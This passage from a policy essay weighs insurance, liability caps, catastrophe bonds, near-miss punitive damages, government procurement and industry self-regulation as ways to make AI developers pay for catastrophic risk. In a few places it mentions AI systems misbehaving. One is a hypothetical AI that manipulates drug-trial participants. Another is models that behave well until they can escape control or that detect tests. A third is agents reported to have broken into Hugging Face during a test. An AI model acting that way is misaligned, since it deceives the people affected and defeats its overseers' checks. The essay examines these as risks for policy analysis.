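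In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. The operator of a large reactor site now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers total more than $15 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to give the victims more.

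American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only seller of the first layer of coverage. Trout reports that ANI employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. Their findings produce an "Engineering Rating Factor", which raises or lowers each plant's premium, and ANI shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the operators. Supporters want this same sequence for AI, in which liability creates a premium and the premium pays for inspections.

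Nuclear insurers also priced a danger they had hardly any data about. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that by the 1970s they expected roughly one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. This turned out to be much more accurate than the estimate in the latest government report at the time, which was one in every 20,000 years.

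Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. It is hard to know how much they deserve, because the government also inspects the plants and can shut them down, and the operators review one another through their own organization. On the arithmetic above, cutting the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves the insurers of a $500 million layer only $0.5 million a year. That may cover an engineer's visit, but it would not lead ANI to demand anything as expensive as the AI safeguard.

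The same limit appears in Europe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, as combining at least €700 million of private insurance with at least €500 million from the country concerned and at least €300 million from the treaty's members together. From this, the paper concludes that private insurance alone cannot cover the potential scale of nuclear liabilities. It also predicts disputes over what would count as an "AI incident", which is less obvious than a release of radiation.

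Trout and Weil disagree about whether to copy the cap. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He wants liability to prevent catastrophes, and a developer has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. Trout replies that a developer cannot pay more than it owns anyway, and that without a cap insurers would charge premiums too high to afford. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

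A $200 billion cap would be high enough for the safeguard in the example, but it would be hard to find someone who can pay that much, since it is ten times the most that Trout thinks a company can insure.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data theft, is a closer test of whether insurers can make fast-changing software safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) judge that insurers' efforts did little to reduce their clients' exposure.

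Insurers usually assessed a client with a long questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) even if it had set it up badly. Since insurers could not easily tell good security from bad, they set most premiums by the client's revenue and industry. A hospital that spent $1 million on better security might pay the same premium as a careless hospital of the same size.

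Insurers could have done more thorough assessments, but clients and brokers wanted quick ones, and an insurer that insisted could lose business to a less demanding competitor. Auditors face much the same pressure. It is discouraging that insurers gave in to it even though their own money was at stake.

Cyber insurers also had poor data. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could usually keep other attacks secret. Past attacks were also an unreliable guide, because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose much faster than insurers expected. Insurers then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

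After a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigators from recording or sharing their findings, in case someone used them in court. This could reduce the client's liability, but insurers learned less about which safeguards had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, and to demand symbolic safeguards that look good in a lawsuit. They think insurers will do better with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and common enough to measure.

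Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have started to learn from it. They now scan clients' systems continuously, get information from the cloud companies that host them, and have agreed to require protections such as multi-factor authentication. CSIS, however, says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would let insurers make clients reduce their risk rather than just price it. Trout's examples suggest that insurers can improve, but AI changes a lot in much less than 20 years.

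He also defends crude premiums. Premiums based on the size of a developer's business don't reward the developer for adopting a safeguard, but they do make rapid expansion more expensive. If developers are deploying systems too quickly, this could usefully slow them down, though the effect would be the same for careful and careless developers of the same size.

Trout's most encouraging precedent is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American laws made employers responsible for injuries at work whether or not anyone had been negligent. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout wants similar no-fault liability for AI catastrophes, so that insurers gain less from hiring lawyers and more from preventing harm. But factory injuries were common enough for insurers to learn which machines needed guards, whereas AI insurers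 will probably have to judge safeguards against catastrophe without a past catastrophe to learn from.

Insurers can test an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant, because they can pay people to attack it and see what it does. Such testing would help them price the risk of ordinary failures, but it is less reliable for catastrophic ones, especially as models get better at detecting tests.

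### Insurers' retreat from AI in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents falls under policies that insurers wrote without considering AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The policy does not mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay. Silent cover does little for safety, since an insurer that does not know it is covering a danger has no reason to inspect it.

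As insurers notice these risks, many are choosing exclusions, clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. Approval allows insurers to use these exclusions but doesn't require it, so they may not all appear in customers' policies.

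Some insurers are moving the other way. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask clients how they govern AI before covering them. But specialist policies will pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS. For an insurer with $50 million at stake, the cut in risk in the example is worth $50,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one inspector.

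Even the largest developers can buy only limited cover. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds. A developer's existing insurance is also unlikely to cover the worst disasters. Trout thinks ordinary policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

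Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that tested generative AI against nine criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed outright on the size of the largest possible loss, how well insurers can judge the frequency of losses, and how much they know about what their clients are doing. It also had trouble with most of the other criteria.

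Losses that arrive together are particularly hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average annual payout is still $10 million, but the insurer now needs $1 billion in reserve.

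According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude accumulated risks they cannot yet cover, such as failures by the companies that supply the models. This is sensible advice for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but the exclusion removes the insurer's reason to watch the frontier developers, whose mistakes could do the most damage.

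The same authors believe that businesses could have billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. For the most extreme risks, they look to pools owned by developers, special liability rules, bonds and governments.

### Making developers buy cover

Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If the law made many AI companies carry $100 million of cover but let insurers choose what to exclude, several insurers would probably compete to sell it, learn from small claims and exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive has little independence from the developer it is supposed to check.

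Trout would instead require only the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use captive insurers, and the policies could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures. His conversations with insurers suggest that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of such cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. A law that required $2 billion without providing a source of that cover could therefore stop frontier development, which Trout does not want.

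Trout would prefer developers to get their insurance from a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If developers refused to set one up, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool. Either institution would probably be the only seller, so developers couldn't shop for a lenient insurer. He argues that mutuals have the best record of preventing losses, partly because members know one another's business and share the benefits of safety research.

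But like the pooled fund for assessors, a mutual could become lenient if all its members wanted it to. Trout points out that no single member would control the board, but that would not stop members from acting on a preference they all share.

A mutual could be larger if its members promised to pay after a disaster, as American nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers share the cost of one another's catastrophic failures, which would give each a reason to monitor the others. If six developers each promised up to $25 billion, the pool could pay $150 billion. A developer that adopted the safeguard would save the pool an average of $150 million a year, but its own share would be only $25 million, so it would still refuse to adopt it.

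If the pool required every member to adopt the safeguard, each developer would also benefit from the other five developers' lower risk. Together, the six reductions in risk would save the pool $900 million a year, or $150 million per member, which is just enough to cover the shortfall. Shared liability can therefore work even if no single company could pay for a catastrophe, but only if the pool can impose rules on its members and the law prevents them from leaving.

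### The government as insurer of last resort

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers paid $32.5 billion in claims and then restricted or stopped selling cover for terrorism. Construction projects stalled because banks often would not lend without it, so the American government agreed to share future losses. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a similar backstop, on the Price-Anderson model, for AI losses too large and too closely connected for private insurers to bear.

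A government backstop could persuade insurers to sell more cover, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to prevent a catastrophe. If taxpayers cover all losses above $20 billion for free, the developer and its insurer can ignore that part of the loss. Trout argues that developers may already be counting on a bailout, so the government might as well charge them for it.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed such a charge, a compulsory fee that developers of models above a certain size would pay for each training run. In the example, a government that covered the whole $500 billion and charged the developer exactly the expected loss would collect $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The developer's $500 million saving would exceed the safeguard's $150 million shortfall, so it would adopt the safeguard.

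This works only if the fee reflects the safeguard. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, roughly how much computing power goes into the model. A fee based only on compute would have the same flaw as cyber premiums based on revenue. Trout makes a similar criticism of the American fund for oil spills, whose main income is a fixed tax on every barrel. To avoid this flaw, the government would have to judge each developer's safety, and the fee would in effect be a tax on danger.

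### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors already use them to take on hurricane and earthquake risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them yearly interest. If a disaster defined in the bond happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage.

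The interest would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety, so safer developers would pay less. Investors would want to know whether the index was accurate, which would make them customers of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Investors would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a disaster. Relying on a court's ruling would be accurate but slow, while using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be quick but might not identify the right disasters.

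Investors in catastrophe bonds demand interest well above their expected loss, particularly when they do not understand the risk well. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and interest of 10% to 14%. At those rates, five developers paying $10 million each could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

High interest rates make the bonds more effective than their size suggests. If investors charge five to seven times their expected loss, cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the developer 0.5% to 0.7% of the amount covered. The safeguard in the example would then pay for itself with $21 billion to $30 billion of cover instead of $150 billion. Under AI Frontiers' higher risk estimate, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% would save at least 5% of the amount covered, and $3 billion of cover could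 be enough.

These savings are possible only if investors believe the safeguard halves the risk, and nobody can yet measure how much it reduces the risk. Investors would also lose money on the bonds just as the disaster brought down AI share prices. AI Frontiers suggests they could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but some may prefer to keep buying hurricane bonds.

### Charging for near misses

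Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, because nobody could pay for the damage afterward. If an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, a court would order the developer to compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system might have waited for a chance to do something worse.

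If there are *N* near misses for every catastrophe, and the developer and its insurer can pay up to *M* for each near miss, punitive damages can make them take into account catastrophic losses of up to *N* × *M*. With 1,000 near misses and $300 million available for each, the limit is $300 billion, twice what the safeguard requires. With only 10 near misses, it is $3 billion, far too little. Ten would be enough if the developer could pay $20 billion for each.

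Courts would also need a way to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could be such a case, but experts might disagree enormously about how close it came to something worse. An overestimate could bankrupt a developer over a minor accident, and an underestimate would leave it with too little reason to change.

The safeguard must also make both near misses and catastrophes less likely. A developer that only trained its systems to avoid small, embarrassing failures would pay less in damages without making a catastrophe less likely. The most dangerous systems might produce few near misses, because a system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape control. Weil accepts that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does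 with medicines.

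## The view that governments can use their purchasing power

An elected government has a more direct reason than an insurer to protect outsiders from an AI catastrophe, because many of the people it would harm can vote. Insurers care about outsiders only as far as the law might make them pay the victims. Governments also buy AI, so they could adopt purchasing rules that require public bodies to buy only from suppliers who meet a stated standard. Through these rules, a government could demand protections that no private customer would pay for.

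Ministers can often change what their departments buy without asking a legislature for an industry-wide law. A developer that dislikes the terms can sell to other buyers, so the industry has less reason to fight the terms. If the standard turns out badly, the government can change it in the next contract.

A government can also raise money that outsiders have no practical way to collect from one another. In the running example, it could use taxes to pay the developer a price high enough to cover the safeguard's $150 million yearly shortfall.

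However, a national government answers only to its own people. About 340 million people live in the United States, or about 7% of the five billion outsiders in the example. If the harm fell evenly, Americans would get about $34 million of the safeguard's $500 million yearly benefit, so they would have little reason to pay $150 million for it. Several governments would have to buy on the same terms, or one government would have to think its own citizens were in particular danger.

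### How one contract could protect everyone

The simplest way for a government to use its purchasing power is to require the safeguard in its contracts. If a contract earns a developer $200 million a year in profit before the cost of the safeguard, the developer still comes out $50 million ahead after paying for it. The safeguard also protects outsiders, who are not party to the contract.

A developer may also find it cheaper to build one product to the stricter standard than to maintain two. How much this helps outsiders depends on the safeguard. Security measures that stop thieves from copying a model protect everyone, whichever customer paid for them, but limits on use are easier to vary between customers. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's court filings describe a separate usage policy for government customers.

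Private buyers may then require the same standard as the government. Using it saves them the work of writing their own, and government demand may have created a supply of auditors and experts they can hire.

### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, measured this kind of imitation. They studied LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. Between 2001 and 2008, some Californian cities required their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet a green standard, usually LEED.

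Cities that adopted these rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. They also compared 80 cities that only bordered a city with a rule with 291 matched cities.

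| Extra per year since the rule began | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Building professionals who passed the LEED exam | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The neighbouring cities are useful evidence because they had no rule, so private builders there could not have been responding to planning officials who favoured green projects to suit their city's policy.

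Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Architects and contractors did not want to learn LEED until builders asked for it, and builders did not want to ask until enough architects knew it. A city that promised to buy green buildings gave architects a reason to learn it first. The rules had no greater effect in cities with greener voters, though they should have if they worked by making people aware of LEED.

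When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the increase in private registrations in cities with a rule was not statistically significant, though the increase in neighbouring cities was. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a summary of an earlier version, reports that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in cities with a rule, but the 2014 estimates are more modest. Those estimates also measure registered buildings, not energy saved.

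AI auditing may be stuck in a similar deadlock. Few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and they have little reason to train more staff until more developers want audits. Government demand for audits could fund that training, and other customers could then hire the new auditors. This would help even if few private buyers copied the government's rule.

Private buyers have less reason to copy a government that buys AI with safeguards. LEED buildings rented for 3% to 5% more than similar buildings, so a builder could follow the city's example out of self-interest. A safeguard that mostly protects strangers doesn't offer buyers that reward. Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about markets where the government buys little and private buyers gain few direct benefits. In maintenance and repair construction, American governments accounted for 26% of spending.

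They also worry that a fixed pass mark may lead suppliers to cluster just above it, including some that would otherwise have done more. And a government may lock in a standard that companies wrote to prevent a stricter law.

### When a supplier's word was not enough

The US defence department has used purchasing rules to improve its suppliers' computer security. Since the end of 2017, companies that handle its sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 federal security requirements. For years, the department mostly relied on the companies' own statements that they complied.

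In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit.

One company's case is not enough to establish how common such reports were, but the defence department's inspector general had already found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls.

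The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It began writing CMMC into contracts in November 2025, at first mostly requiring companies to assess themselves. Many contracts were due to require an independent assessment from 10 November 2026, and the department expected more than 75,000 companies to need one. Hardly any of them would have sought the certificate without the rule, because it has little use outside defence work. It is too early to say how many break-ins the certificates will prevent.

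CMMC is a good precedent for creating demand for certification, but because the Defense Department wanted to protect its own information, the program is a poor model for protecting outsiders. An AI developer could exaggerate its safeguards as easily as MORSECORP exaggerated its security, so a purchasing rule for AI should also require independent checks. However, contractors choose and pay their own CMMC assessors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. A government buying AI could avoid this conflict by appointing the assessor itself.

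### What AI purchasing rules ask for

The main official rules on buying AI protect the buying agency and the people it makes decisions about. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, requires agencies to protect government data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit.

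These requirements help some outsiders, such as people claiming benefits, who have no contract with the developer. But they cover what the agency does with the system, so a terrorist could still misuse the same model elsewhere. They also exempt national security systems. Purchasing rules can also be short-lived. M-25-22 replaced a memorandum that the previous administration had issued only six months earlier.

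Another memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The American government is therefore willing to use its purchases to influence how general-purpose models behave. It could use the same method against catastrophic risk, but M-26-04 does not do so.

In March 2025, the European Union updated its voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The clauses cover matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The EU put developers' duties on catastrophic risk in the AI Act, which binds them whoever their customers are. Britain's Procurement Policy Note 017, also from 2025, is mainly about transparency and includes optional questions about how suppliers use AI to write bids and deliver services.

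None of these texts requires a developer to show that its model will refuse to help make a biological weapon, or that its experimental systems will stay contained. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which would come closer to such a requirement if it passed.

### How much a developer would lose by refusing

Anthropic's share prospectus gives some idea of how much frontier developers depend on public contracts. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts account for less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. If the same share applied, governments paid it less than $163 million in those six months, or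 about $330 million a year at most.

To cover the $150 million shortfall in the example, Anthropic would have to keep at least 46 cents of every dollar from governments as profit. If the true share is well below 1%, the company would be better off financially losing its government customers than adopting the safeguard.

The estimate may be too low. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, which would have reduced its public sales. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) also reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through cloud providers. Some of that revenue may have come from agencies buying Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon or Google.

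Other developers may depend more on the state. SpaceX, which now makes AI models as well as rockets, told investors that good relations with American agencies were critical to its business. A government could threaten SpaceX's rocket contracts to influence how the company develops AI, but the government would need to want safer AI more than it wanted the rockets.

Governments can also extend their demands to all their suppliers. When the defence department excluded Anthropic in 2026, it also stopped its contractors from using Claude in defence work. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic had an incentive to give a high figure because it was trying to win a lawsuit. But if the figure is roughly right, the department had far more leverage than its direct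 purchases suggest, and the business at stake was worth easily more than the safeguard would cost.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The department used this leverage to demand fewer restrictions. By Anthropic's account, the department began using Claude in March 2025 and insisted in September that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

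In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This was also a purchasing rule, and it favoured developers that set fewer limits. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused the day before. In March, his department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

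Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes the department's position that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and private vendors should not dictate how. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argues present models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves and worries about the effects of surveillance on civil life.

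The two sides disagree about what the limits were. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's petition describes only the two narrower prohibitions.

Two courts have ruled differently under the two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor but that its measures were "illegal and baseless", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

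On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", whereas the first is about adversaries. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the company's motives did not matter.

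Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling could apply to every government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

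The majority's reasoning should worry anyone who hopes that public buyers will reward safeguards. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the department's operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Developers also train models to refuse to help make biological weapons. The dispute did not concern such refusals, but it shows that a public customer can treat a built-in restriction as a defect.

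The department also wanted Claude's abilities. CNBC, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Judge Lin noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. A customer that needs a product this badly will find it hard to refuse to buy it over a missing safeguard.

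Armed forces have unusual reasons to want few limits, and a health service might write very different terms. But a developer can turn down a public customer. Anthropic kept its two restrictions at a cost it estimates in the billions, and still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Another developer could accept similar losses to avoid a safeguard it disliked.

### Dangers outside the contract

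A purchasing rule binds only suppliers that want the government's contracts. The careless developer in the earlier example, whose risk mattered most, may not want them if it sells mainly to consumers, gives its models away or works in a rival country.

Even a willing supplier may do dangerous things that the contract does not cover. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a standard for finished products would not have applied to those agents. A government could instead set conditions for the whole company and buy only from developers that contain all their experimental systems.

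European law makes this difficult. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires the conditions a public body sets to relate to what it is buying. They can cover how the supplier produces those goods or services, but not the supplier's general corporate policies. A ministry could probably ask how a developer trained and tested the model on offer, but it would have a much weaker claim to inspect experiments on an unreleased successor, which may be more dangerous.

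## The view that shared reputation will discipline developers

A developer can avoid a government's purchasing rules by selling to other customers, but it can't stop people from blaming it for a competitor's accident. After a severe enough disaster, voters and lawmakers might turn against every AI company, including the careful ones. Careful developers therefore have a selfish reason to make careless ones improve, and they understand the technology far better than most ministries do. They could insist that every developer pass an independent audit and refuse to cooperate with any that won't. A developer's rivals would then create demand for certification, which the sceptics' argument doesn't account for.

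The leading developers also have much more to lose than an insurer. An insurer might have $2 billion at stake in a catastrophe, while the developers and their parent companies are worth trillions.

### The reputation commons

King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in the same industry share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource that many people share, such as the fish in a sea. Each fisherman keeps the whole profit from an extra catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock, so together they may catch too many. Barnett and King (2008) explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that firms share a reputation commons whenever one firm's conduct changes what people think of the others, usually because people can't tell which firms are safe. Governments may also punish a whole industry because they can't identify the culprits. American officials charged all chemical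 producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps when they could not work out which firms had contributed to them.

Earlier studies that Barnett and King cite suggest that rivals often lose when a company has an accident, although they could instead gain some of its customers. When a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

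Suppose a careless developer refuses the safeguard in the running example because of its $150 million yearly shortfall. It has five careful rivals worth $500 billion each, and a disaster would reduce each rival's value by 10%, or $50 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $50 million a year to each rival and $250 million to all five. None of them would cover the shortfall alone, but if they split it, each would pay $30 million a year for protection worth $50 million.

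If a disaster would cost each rival 30% of its value, any one of them could pay the whole shortfall and break even. A loss that large is easy to imagine because a government could respond to a catastrophe by banning the training of new models. The arithmetic therefore supports this view better than it supported insurance.

But the rivals can free-ride. If one of the five refuses to pay, the other four can pay $37.5 million each and still gain more than they spend, while the fifth is protected for free. Each firm would therefore prefer to let the other four pay. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of trade associations, notes that firms can get many of an association's benefits without joining it. She found that associations had imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe.

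A firm can also join an industry programme and then cheat. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) describe how bad performers may join to hide among good ones, and how members may adopt the rules on paper without following them. If outsiders can't tell which members follow the rules, the programme conceals poor performance.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King put the deaths at 3,000 to 10,000, and other estimates are higher. Most of the dead lived nearby and had bought nothing from the company. Union Carbide's chairman called the disaster an issue for the whole industry, and the American public seems to have agreed. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

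In 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as emergency planning and pollution prevention, but set no pollution targets. Each firm graded its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

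King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release reports that plants must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what was normal for its size and line of business. Firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and they improved no faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

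Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the same period. A member could therefore point to real progress since joining, even though non-members did at least as well. King and Lenox also mention a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more fully.

Using data up to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

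The same two researchers found better results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, and counts work accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had about 1.6 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.1 at other plants. But firms with dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so the raw comparison could make the programme look worse than it was.

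To correct for this, the researchers looked for something that made firms more likely to join but didn't affect accidents. The law already required some firms to cut certain air pollutants, so they had less to lose by promising to cut pollution, and equipment that cleans chimney emissions does little to prevent explosions. Using this method, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the larger estimate was only weakly significant and that the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

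Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to firms' costs and benefits to explain why accidents fell when pollution did not. Preventing accidents depends heavily on managers' attention and can lower a firm's insurance and liability costs, while cutting pollution takes expensive equipment and may earn nothing. The victims also differ, since work accidents mostly hurt a firm's own workers and pollution spreads to the neighbours. If both findings are right, Responsible Care worked where members had their own reasons to improve but failed where most of the benefit went to outsiders.

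From 2005 the association required members to get certified by an outside auditor, which should have made cheating harder. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after this change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that the change had no measurable effect on how fast members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants.

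These studies could have missed a modest improvement, but they suggest that adding an auditor won't do much to fix a weak code. In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), the American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under outside audit and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell how much the programme contributed to that fall.

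Responsible Care did better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, using a sample of 735 firms. They measured how the shares of other firms with chemical operations moved in the five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the launch.

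The improvement came mainly from accidents at member firms, which did less damage than before to other firms' shares. Barnett and King suggest that members had become better at reassuring people, by giving plant tours before accidents and responding quickly and in coordination afterwards. But the programme protected members' shares no more than non-members', so a firm could stay out and still benefit, as the theory of free-riding predicts.

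Public anger gave chemical companies their reason to change, but Responsible Care seems to have calmed that anger faster than it reduced pollution. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by managing public perception instead of addressing the problem. AI developers could do the same with a certificate that reassured outsiders without making them much safer.

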